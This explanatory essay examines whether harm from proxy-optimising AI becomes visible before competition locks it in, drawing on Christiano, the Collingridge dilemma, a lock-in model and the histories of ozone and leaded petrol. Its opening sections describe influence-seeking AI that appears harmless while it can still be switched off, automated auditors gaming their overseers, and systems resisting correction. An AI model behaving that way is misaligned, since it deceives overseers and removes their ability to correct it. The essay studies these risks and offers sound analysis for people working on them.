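# Whether harm from proxy-optimising AI becomes visible before competition locks it in

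## What is the dispute about timing?

People who build an AI system usually give it a number to raise. Their actual goal, such as useful search results or safe streets, is often hard to measure, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that tends to go along with the goal and stands in for it, as clicks stand in for usefulness. At first the proxy and the goal mostly move together. As the system gets better at raising the proxy, it finds more ways to raise it that do nothing for the goal or damage it. *Proxy drift* is the widening gap between proxy and goal that results.

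In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) argued that proxy drift across a whole economy could slowly cause people to lose their say over the future. Whether this happens depends a good deal on when the damage becomes visible. Firms and governments can agree to change course if they see it early enough, as they eventually did over lead in petrol and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. But if the damage appears late, competition may already have driven out everyone who held back, and reversing course may require more sacrifice than anyone will accept.

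### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives an example from policing. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' promotion and pay. Cities became much safer at first. But leaving crimes unrecorded also lowers the reported crime rate, and under-reporting spread. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight. The misreporting eventually came to light, partly because the people responsible knew what they had done and could tell interviewers.

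The usual AI example is the recommender system, the software that picks the next post or video on a social media site. The company can count clicks but can't easily measure whether they left anyone better off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Clarke cites, claims that such software raises clicks partly by changing its users. He argues that people with more extreme views click more predictably, so content that pushes users towards such views raises clicks. His claim is about what the proxy rewards, not how large the effect has been. It matters for detection because, unlike in the police case, nobody has to falsify anything. The click counts are accurate, and the people best placed to complain are the ones whose tastes have shifted.

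Christiano gives a reason to expect machine learning to widen such gaps. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and use it to find the message most likely to succeed. Helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because it requires understanding why an action leads to good outcomes, which trial and error doesn't provide. Machine learning is largely trial and error on an enormous scale, so it improves the ability to persuade Bob more than the ability to advise him. It likewise does more to help institutions lower reported crime than prevent crime, and raise reported life satisfaction than help people live good lives. Institutions already tend to pursue the more measurable goal in each case, and machine learning would push them further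 in that direction.

Proxy drift can cause harm without an AI system that seeks power, a danger Christiano treats separately in the second part of his essay. An *influence-seeking system* acts to gain or keep power, beyond raising the proxy its makers gave it. Training keeps whatever scores well, and such a system would score well because doing so helps it gain influence. It would have reason to look harmless while people could still switch it off, and catastrophe might come suddenly, as a cascade of failures during a war or a natural disaster. Proxy drift happens in the open, but the damage is hard to recognise. A recommender that makes its users more extreme, for example, is succeeding by the only measure it has. Christiano sees no clear line between the two dangers and expects drift to turn gradually into influence-seeking. The period of drift matters most for timing because he regards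 it as the last in which people could still act.

### Christiano's argument, step by step

In the story, AI is widely used, but there is no general method for making AI systems try to do what their users want. Corporations use profit as a proxy for value to customers, police forces use complaints and the public's reported sense of security, and legislators use the appearance of dealing with real problems. Over time, each proxy stops tracking its goal. Profit comes mostly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and complaints fall because they are suppressed.

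At first, people notice the harm, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses case by case. Christiano accepts that this works early on. But as automated systems multiply and interact, finding their faults becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people hand that task to machines as well. These machines also learn by trial and error, so they too need a measurable target. An automated auditor might, for instance, learn to produce reports that satisfy its overseers. The original problem then recurs in the machines doing the oversight, where it is harder to see. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. Competition to automate pushes towards more systems and less human labour on each.

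Christiano argues that there may be no single point at which a consensus forms that things have gone wrong. Many ordinary people will vaguely sense this, and there may be populist pushes for reform, but he expects these to be poorly aimed. He expects honest disagreement among intellectual elites, because people will really be getting richer for a while and the forces taking control away from them will look much like familiar ones, such as corporate lobbying or hired managers putting their own interests before their employers'. A sensible person could conclude that the situation is no worse than the earlier world of shareholders and corrupt officials.

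In Christiano's account, some states may slow down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", which discourages others from following. The discouragement is stronger because the systems elsewhere are also raising the appearance of prosperity, one of their easily measured goals. By then, a large-scale attempt at repair would lower the numbers that millions of automated systems work to raise, so those systems would in effect work against it. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, Christiano gave two reasons why people could not just take the work back from the machines. Leaving would be a hard coordination problem, because people would have no other comparably efficient way to get things done. They would also be unsure whether things were going badly until the machines were in a position to stop them. He compared the result to a very rich person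 whose orders never achieve anything and who can't find out whom to hold responsible.

This story describes mechanisms, with no data behind it and no dates for its steps. Christiano also qualified it in the discussion under the essay, where he wrote that his median expectation was that people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He conceded there that the slow decline might be brief, with an outright takeover by AI systems perhaps a year or so later. He told Filan that his best guess for the gap between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete was one to five years. So the decline is gradual in that no single day marks it, but it could still happen quickly.

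Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, doubted in the same discussion that the in-between world would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo the kind of damage that click-maximising causes. If they have lost the power to do that, he said, they will go on to lose nearly everything. His objection bears on the patching step because it assumes that AI can help repair damage faster than it causes more. That depends on whether people can check the AI's work, which Christiano doubts.

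### The hope that control catches up

Those who hold the opposing view point out that industrial societies have repeatedly deployed something harmful on a vast scale, discovered the harm, and stopped or at least contained it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why this happens even though regulators usually start late. Americans, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Advocates of control tend to lose at first but do better over time, because the evidence for control grows with the harmful activity and because the dispute over whether control is feasible prompts engineers to make it cheaper. The article cites estimates that respiratory illness from American coal-fired power killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, and credits tighter controls with the fall.

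Ozone depletion is a harder case, so it supports the optimist more strongly. Nobody knew that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere until two chemists, Molina and Rowland, worked out the mechanism in the 1970s, when the chemicals were already in large-scale use. Control still came, though it took longer and met more resistance than it does for familiar pollutants. On this view, nobody needs to foresee the harm of a new technology or be unusually wise, as long as the damage leaves evidence that accumulates with use and a rule binds everyone, so that no firm loses customers to its rivals by restraining itself.

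In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control that lags and then catches up counts as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. The article also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies whose risks are hardest to manage. "AI" covers many different capabilities whose effects depend heavily on how people use them, which makes harm harder to trace and rules harder to target. The historical record is therefore good evidence that societies can stop a harm they did not foresee, but weaker evidence that they will do so in time when the cause is diffuse and delay makes it impossible to reverse course.

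### The Collingridge dilemma

Both camps are arguing over a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

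*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were well known, but change was hard because other technologies had come to depend on the car and would have to change too. Interest groups also form around a technology and defend it.

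Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling point out that he also proposed remedies that later writers mostly neglect, such as keeping several technical options open and favouring many small units over a few very large ones. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much is worth spending. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because knowledge comes gradually. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was far easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908. There is often a period before a technology becomes entrenched when people know something about its effects and can still make changes.

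The dispute about AI is over whether there is a period when the harm is visible and can still be corrected, and how long it lasts. Christiano's version of the problem is harsher than Collingridge's in two respects. First, the harm from cars became apparent more or less by itself, because smog got worse regardless of sales figures. When AI systems are optimised to raise reported satisfaction and lower complaints, they change the same measures that should reveal the harm, so waiting longer may not make it any clearer. Second, Collingridge describes late control as "costly and slow", while in Christiano's story it eventually becomes impossible.

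### Three delays

The same damage can be serious but correctable, or permanent, depending on three spans of time. The *visibility delay* runs from wide deployment until people have detected the damage and broadly agree on its cause. The *response delay* runs from that agreement until a binding restraint takes effect. The *time to lock-in* runs from wide deployment until people are no longer able or willing to do what correction requires. Correction can succeed only if the visibility delay and the response delay together are shorter than the time to lock-in.

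The same harm and the same science can lead to different outcomes depending on when lock-in happens. Suppose a harmful practice spreads widely, researchers agree on the cause after fifteen years, and a binding rule follows ten years later. If lock-in would have happened at year forty, the rule arrives in time, though society has suffered twenty-five years of damage and a large bill. If lock-in happened at year twenty, the rule is useless, even though researchers had agreed on the cause five years before.

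Vague public unease does not end the visibility delay, because it gives lawmakers nothing definite to restrain. This is why the lack of a moment of consensus, which Christiano describes, matters so much. The lock-in at issue comes from competition. A *cautious firm* gives up some measured performance to limit proxy drift. *Competitive selection* is the process by which better-performing firms, states or practices gain share while others shrink, exit or imitate them, and it puts cautious firms at a disadvantage year after year. *Competitive lock-in* is the state at the end of that process, in which no actor can change course alone and too few can change course together. Clarke describes other mechanisms that can delay or block a return, including the loss of the human skills that could replace the machines.

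The three spans are linked. A dramatic accident can end the visibility delay overnight and also postpone lock-in by making people willing to give up more to go back. The pace of AI progress affects all three, and Clarke is unsure whether faster progress helps or hurts. He suggests that people might have acted on climate change sooner if its effects had appeared faster. But if change is too fast, the first warning may be the disaster itself. He leans tentatively towards thinking that faster progress is worse, because institutions move slowly even after something has alarmed them. Rapid progress may bring both the evidence and the lock-in forward by years, while a legislature or a treaty conference still takes about as long to act.

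## How can the delay before harm is seen be compared with the time to lock-in?

The small model below, made for this reference, illustrates how the delays and the speed of competition combine. Its numbers are examples, not estimates for AI.

### From exposure to restraint

Suppose schools adopt AI tutoring software that its makers have tuned to raise test scores. Pupils who lean on it learn less, but the gap opens only after two years, when the work gets harder. That is *latency*, the time from exposure to damage. Another four years pass before anyone has a credible signal, because the usual measure of learning is the test score, which the software keeps high. That is *detection*. Researchers then spend three years ruling out phones and a changed syllabus before most of them agree on the cause, which is *attribution*. Latency, detection and attribution make up the visibility delay, nine years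 in this example. If a binding rule takes three more years, the total is twelve. The condition for correction in time then becomes

latency + detection + attribution + response delay < time to lock-in

Splitting up the delay helps because different things shorten each part. More frequent and independent testing speeds up detection but can't make the damage appear sooner. Attribution is faster if some schools never bought the software, because their pupils form a *comparison group*, people who weren't exposed to a system and can be compared with those who were. The stages can also overlap. Theorists sometimes work out a cause before anyone has measured the damage, in which case adding the stages together overstates the delay.

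### How long cautious firms last

The right-hand side of the inequality depends on how fast competition works. Let *s*, the growth advantage, be the yearly growth rate of firms that fully optimise the proxy minus that of cautious firms. If the proxy-optimising firms grow by 25% a year and the cautious ones by 5%, *s* is roughly 0.2. Let *x* be the cautious firms' market share, starting at *x*₀.

Each group grows in proportion to its size, so the ratio of cautious to proxy-optimising business shrinks at the rate s. That ratio is x/(1 − x), the odds that a randomly chosen unit of business is cautious. After t years,

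x/(1 − x) = [x0/(1 − x0)] · exp(−s·t)

Written in terms of the share x, this is the replicator equation, dx/dt = −s·x·(1 − x), which biologists and economists use to describe competition between types. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives the same equation for two kinds of trader. Nobody in such a model has to calculate the best strategy, because imitation and capital flows are enough to make the better-performing type more common. If its advantage is constant, it replaces the other type along an S-shaped curve, which *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) obtains for rival products.

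Now let c be the smallest cautious share that still leaves a way back. Cautious firms keep a working alternative alive, along with people who know how to run it and have a commercial reason to support a rule. Below c, the model assumes, too little of this remains for a joint change of course. Setting the share equal to c and solving for time gives

time to lock-in = (1/s) · ln{[x0/(1 − x0)] · [(1 − c)/c]}

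If cautious firms start with half the market and c is 5%, the expression in braces is 19, and its natural logarithm is about 2.94. Lock-in then takes about 59 years at s = 0.05, 15 years at 0.2 and 3 years at 1.0. The table gives lock-in times for other thresholds with the same starting share.

| Threshold c | s = 0.05 | s = 0.2 | s = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 years | 7 years | 1.4 years |
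| 10% | 44 years | 11 years | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 59 years | 15 years | 2.9 years |
| 1% | 92 years | 23 years | 4.6 years |

An error in s matters much more than an error in c. If the true threshold c is 1% rather than 5%, cautious firms last a little over 50% longer. If the true s is five times the estimate, they last a fifth as long.

The formula can also be used to find the largest s that a given delay allows. With the same starting share and threshold, a total delay of D years leaves enough cautious firms only if s is below 2.94/D. For the tutoring software's twelve-year delay, the limit is about 0.25. The histories of ozone depletion and leaded petrol suggest total delays of about 13 and 72 years, though both figures depend on where the count begins. The corresponding limits on s are about 0.23 and 0.04, so a growth advantage of 10% a year would leave enough cautious firms for correction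 after the 13-year delay but not after the 72-year one.

None of this explains the size of s. *Levels of structural change* (2020), which applies the equation to firms, points out that nobody can observe relative fitness directly, so equating it with relative growth is true by definition. The formula turns a growth gap into a date, but the gap has to be estimated from data on real markets.

### If the assumptions fail

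The calculation holds s constant, which is doubtful once customers start to notice harm. Suppose s is 0.2 for ten years and then falls to 0.05 because some customers leave the worst firms. Cautious firms then hold about 12% of the market, and their share falls to 5% in year 29 instead of year 15. If customers notice in year 14, the same fall in s postpones lock-in only to year 17, so their reaction delays lock-in much less when it comes late. If their reaction made s negative, cautious firms would begin to regain market share.

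Noticing harm doesn't lower s unless customers can tell which firms cause it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, studied this problem for families of AI systems that compete for resources. Helping people slows a family's growth somewhat, while the benefits of a healthier human population go to every family, including those that contribute nothing. Selection favours the helpful families only if people direct support to them, for instance by restoring them first after a shared failure, and only while the systems still depend on that support. Lo and Zhao add that identifying the helpful systems takes effort, and that people who don't make the effort also benefit from it, so the habit may die out. Customers of ordinary firms are similarly tempted to leave the checking to others.

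The basic formula also leaves out any late penalty for firms whose proxies fail. A crash that halved every proxy-optimising firm and spared the cautious ones would double the odds x/(1 − x). This would delay lock-in by (ln 2)/s, or about fourteen years at s = 0.05, three and a half years at 0.2 and eight months at 1.0. Such a crash every three and a half years would cancel an s of 0.2. A crash that halved all firms would not change the odds.

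*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) identifies a related weakness in market discipline. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that value both the firm's profit and a proxy score, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. When agents everywhere divert capacity to the score, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. This makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which draws agents back to it. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss common to all firms, which lowers expected profit but not the proxy score. Agents then have less incentive to return to useful work, and the economy can settle in either a low-diversion or a high-diversion state. When Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values, their central answers produced a single state with fairly little diversion. Those answers are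 guesses and therefore weak evidence about real markets, but the mechanism shows why a loss shared by all firms is a poor substitute for a penalty on the firms responsible.

The growth advantage may also change as cautious firms become rarer. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, a trading style loses its advantage as more traders adopt it, and the market can settle into a stable mix of styles. Cautious AI firms might survive in the same way by serving buyers who insist on care, such as hospitals. If their rivals' advantage vanished once the cautious share fell to 10%, the share would never reach the 5% threshold, and the time to lock-in would be infinite.

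*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) gives a reason to fear the opposite. It models AI farmers who must trade with each other to produce beer, and who can either send some of it to humans or invest it all in expansion. Some farmers share with humans and refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't follow the same rule. Suppose these farmers give away half their beer, and the only other farmers are selfish ones who keep everything. If rule-followers make up a share x of all farmers, a rule-follower finds a willing partner with probability x and keeps half the output, while a selfish farmer finds one with probability 1 − x and keeps all of it. The two types grow equally fast when x/2 = 1 − x, which gives x = 2/3. Below that share, the rule-followers decline, and they decline faster as willing partners become scarce. In Chassang's simulations with language models, generosity lasted longer under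 this strict enforcement than under simple altruism, but then collapsed more steeply. Under the longest-lasting rule, farmers shared and excluded others only when enough farmers did the same.

If cautious AI firms likewise depend on each other, through shared standards or suppliers, the point of no return could be far above 5%. A market judged by a fixed threshold might then look healthy even after its decline had become self-sustaining.

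New entrants that use cautious methods can keep the cautious share from falling towards zero. If 1% of proxy-optimising business switched to cautious methods each year, the cautious share would level off at 5% with s = 0.2. With s = 1.0, 5% would have to switch each year to reach the same level. Founders who leave large firms to start more careful ones could provide some of this shift, but only if investors are willing to back slower-growing companies.

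### The value of waiting

Even if correction would probably come in time, people must decide how widely to deploy a technology while they are learning about it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the economic argument for holding back. They considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area when people might later learn how much the area was worth. Waiting then has extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value*, because it keeps both choices open until the information arrives. According to the OECD, the argument applies only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

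Suppose developing now brings an immediate benefit of 10. Whether development happens now or later, it will also bring either a gain of 100, with probability 80%, or a loss of 100, with probability 20%. Someone who ignores the chance to learn expects 70 from developing now and 60 from developing later, so they develop now. If they expect to learn the outcome before deciding, they can wait and develop only if it is a gain, which is worth 80. The quasi-option value is 20, the amount that learning adds to the 60 expected from developing later. If the immediate benefit were 30, developing now would be worth 90 and would be the better choice, even though it is irreversible.

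The argument depends on the timing inequality because waiting adds value only if the answer arrives while it can still be used, and only if whoever waits can keep the option open until then. A single firm that holds back while its rivals expand loses share at the rate s, so it preserves little by waiting. A government that can hold back the whole market is in a better position, provided other countries don't take over the business.

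Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguished two ways the answer might arrive. Under *independent learning*, information comes from research or the passage of time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Under *dependent learning*, only development produces it, as when an oil company must drill to learn what is under the seabed. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, though how much depends on whether a few test wells are enough. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common for environmental harm, since biologists can study a forest without anyone cutting it down. Economists who have reached opposite conclusions about AI differ over which kind of learning applies.

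### Slow or fast adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) concluded that society should adopt a technology like generative AI gradually. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched can't go back. Acemoglu and Lensman mention language models in secondary schools as a possible case, since schools might be unable to stop using them even after finding that they harm learning.

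Their example assumes that the initial probability of a disaster lying ahead is 20%, that its expected arrival time is twenty years if it exists, and that half the sectors using the technology would be unable to leave. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capability, and because a short delay then matters less to the total value of future output. Firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, and temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors would help.

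The result assumes independent learning, meaning that society grows more confident with each year that passes without a disaster, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread.

Their learning process has the same mathematical form as the replicator equation. Without bad news, the odds that a disaster lies ahead shrink by about 5% a year, just as the odds for cautious firms shrink at the rate s. Combining the two rates gives the chance that a real danger would become visible before lock-in. With the 5% threshold, that chance is about 95% at s = 0.05, 52% at 0.2 and 14% at 1.0. These figures are optimistic, because people in the model recognise the disaster as soon as it strikes, and proxy drift may not produce a single event that people could recognise.

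Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He considers two periods in which wider use of a harmful technology makes its harm more likely to be discovered. If people can reverse adoption, they should often adopt quickly and stop if the technology proves harmful. This can be right even when its expected harms at first seem to outweigh its expected benefits.

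Suppose in his model that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and that there is a 35% chance the technology is harmful, in which case the damage is 3. Suppose also that people value the second period at 90% of the first. Full adoption then loses 0.05 on average in the first period. But it also shows people whether to continue, and a 65% chance of a safe benefit in the second period is worth far more than the loss. If people can undo adoption, they should adopt fully at once. If they can't, the best first-period level falls to a little under half. Immediate full adoption is justified in this example only because people learn from using the technology and can easily stop.

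Gans's assumption that people learn about harm through use fits proxy drift better in one respect. Laboratory tests can find direct effects, but they may miss what happens when millions of people change their behaviour in response to a system. His example is a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but has broader effects once deployed. However, in his model more use always makes harm more likely to be seen, which may not be true of a system that distorts the measures used to judge it. Once everyone uses a system, there are also no non-users to compare them with, so a trial on half the population can be more informative than a launch to everyone.

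Reversing course is also less certain than the argument for speed requires. Gans himself warns that by the time harm emerges, the dominant design may be so far ahead that regulators have no practical alternative. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped early reactor choices that constrained later designs. He would fund research on rival approaches to AI even while one of them dominates the market. In a later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended small experiments that could expose harm while people can still limit it. This recommendation is much closer to gradual adoption than his argument for speed first suggests.

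Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combined learning through time with learning through use. They found that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result for a regulator who doesn't know how firms learn or how far firms' interests differ from society's. The limit caps how much a technology can scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A binding cap on every firm in a market would also reduce s, since no firm could outgrow the others by more than the cap allowed. However, their model has a single developer and no foreign rival that could ignore the limit.

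Competition from a rival limits how long a developer can wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a case where safety research must reduce the danger from the most advanced model by a factor of 57 to meet a ceiling on monthly risk. That takes at least 17.2 months with all available computing power devoted to safety. The deadline is 30 months, with 18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay before a rival could catch up. Both limits can be met only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. The numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

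## How long did it take to notice and stop ozone depletion and leaded petrol?

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped to create both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Each solved a problem cheaply and spread around the world. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs 13 years after chemists first described the danger, while leaded petrol stayed on sale in the United States for 72 years after its manufacture killed workers. These totals, used in the previous section, count from a scientific warning in one case and from deaths in the other, so the stages of each delay are more informative than the totals.

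### Ozone depletion

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. Around 1931, a joint venture of General Motors and DuPont began selling CFCs, which don't burn and are barely toxic, as replacements. After the Second World War, manufacturers also put them in spray cans, foams and industrial solvents. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air far out over the Atlantic, but he saw no conceivable hazard in them.

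Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, came to a very different conclusion in a paper in *Nature* in 1974. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, which holds most of the ozone. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, and each atom starts a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

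The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Molina and Rowland identified the cause of this harm before anyone had measured it.

American regulators acted quickly at first. In 1978 they banned CFCs from most spray cans, which then made up about half of American CFC use and for which manufacturers already had other propellants. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but maintained that no such evidence existed. The effort then stalled. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents grew every year, and DuPont cut back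 its search for substitutes because it no longer expected further rules.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. They could detect the fall because the station had kept ozone records since 1957. American scientists have taken similar readings at the South Pole since 1962, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). Both records began before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer.

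A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values. CeSIA's *Risk Amplifiers*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives a common version of the story, in which NASA missed the hole because its software ignored readings far from the expected range. NASA scientists later said that the software marked such readings as doubtful but kept them, and that the team was still checking them when Farman's paper came out. In both accounts, an assumption about which values were plausible slowed detection, and an independent instrument on the ground confirmed that the low values were real.

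Scientists still disagreed about the cause, with some blaming changing winds and others the solar cycle. Molina and Rowland's original reaction cycle could not explain so large a loss. The missing step turned out to be reactions on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds, which form only in extreme cold. In August and September 1987, researchers flew aircraft into the hole and found that chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) rose where ozone fell. They announced the result two weeks after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September.

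Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the cause of the ozone hole was settled. They already had a framework in the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem, according to the UN's meteorological agency, WMO (2025). The convention set no limits on CFCs. The protocol set modest ones, requiring industrial countries to halve their consumption by about the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the parties acted on a theory and on models, with no proof that CFCs had caused damage.

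DuPont changed its position in two steps. In 1986 it accepted that the world needed limits on CFCs, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone. On 4 March 1988 its chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. They brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the replacements.

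Two provisions kept countries from staying outside the treaty and selling the chemicals its members gave up. First, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and later restrictions covered exports and products containing CFCs. As more countries joined, the market open to non-members shrank. Second, poorer countries received a ten-year delay and, from the London meeting of 1990, a fund to pay for the switch. China and India joined only after the fund existed. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes how an executive committee manages the fund, while UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects. The London meeting also turned the planned halving into a full phase-out, which later meetings brought forward.

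The ozone layer is still recovering, long after the chemicals that deplete it were banned. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that the agency co-sponsors a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment, WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. Chlorine and bromine can linger in the air for decades to centuries, and IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) adds that old insulation and landfills still leak the banned chemicals. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and emissions from ozone-depleting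 chemicals used as industrial raw materials could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

Even a well-measured signal is noisy from year to year. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Someone with only those two years of data would have wrongly concluded that the ozone layer was getting worse. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the increase to unusual weather and still expects recovery later this century. Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 level. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) separated the treaty's effect from natural variation by looking for the pattern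 across seasons and altitudes that falling chlorine should produce, and found it.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment and wastes power. Filling stations began selling the treated fuel in 1923. People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous, and tetraethyl lead is especially dangerous because it passes through the skin. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after hallucinations and convulsions, and more than thirty others fell ill. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and its maker, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, suspended sales the following spring.

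The US Surgeon General called a one-day conference in May 1925, where industry speakers described the additive as essential to progress and the deaths as a problem of factory safety. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, objected that nobody could control lead once it left millions of exhaust pipes. *A "Gift of God"?* (1985), a history of the controversy by David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, quotes a prediction by the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson. He expected the poisoning to develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use, and many cars would be unable to run on anything else, before the public and the government noticed. Henderson was describing the problem this report examines, whether harm becomes visible before lock-in, five decades before Collingridge.

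The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban. But it also warned that wider and longer use might cause harm its study could not detect, and it asked for continuing, publicly funded research. Sales resumed in 1926. Congress never funded the research, so a laboratory paid for by the lead and car industries did most of it for roughly forty years.

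Robert Kehoe, who ran that laboratory and was Ethyl's medical adviser, offered to recommend withdrawal if anyone could show him actual harm. Jerome Nriagu calls this the "show me the data" paradigm in his 1998 history of Kehoe's dispute with Clair Patterson. It put the burden of proof on people who had no money for studies, and it allowed sales to continue in the meantime. As a comparison group, Kehoe tested villagers in rural Mexico who had hardly any contact with cars. He found lead in them too and concluded that it was a natural part of the human body, but the villagers had been exposed to lead through the glazes on their pottery.

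Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, discovered the error by accident. He had measured the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, which required a laboratory that kept out lead from the surrounding air. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he calculated how much lead people would carry if nobody mined or burned it, and estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times that amount. He derived this natural level from rocks and seawater, whereas Kehoe had compared contaminated people with other contaminated people. Patterson and his colleagues later extended the record with old snow from Greenland.

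Efforts to reduce smog did more than this research to start the phase-out. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by about 90% within a few years, and they chose the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that relies on platinum. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded fuel for its new cars. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large filling stations to offer it from 1974, and most new American cars had converters from the 1975 model year. As old cars left the road, the market for leaded petrol shrank.

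The EPA also began to limit lead on health grounds in 1973, and Ethyl sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court decided that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without waiting for proof of actual harm. This reversed the standard Kehoe had set half a century earlier.

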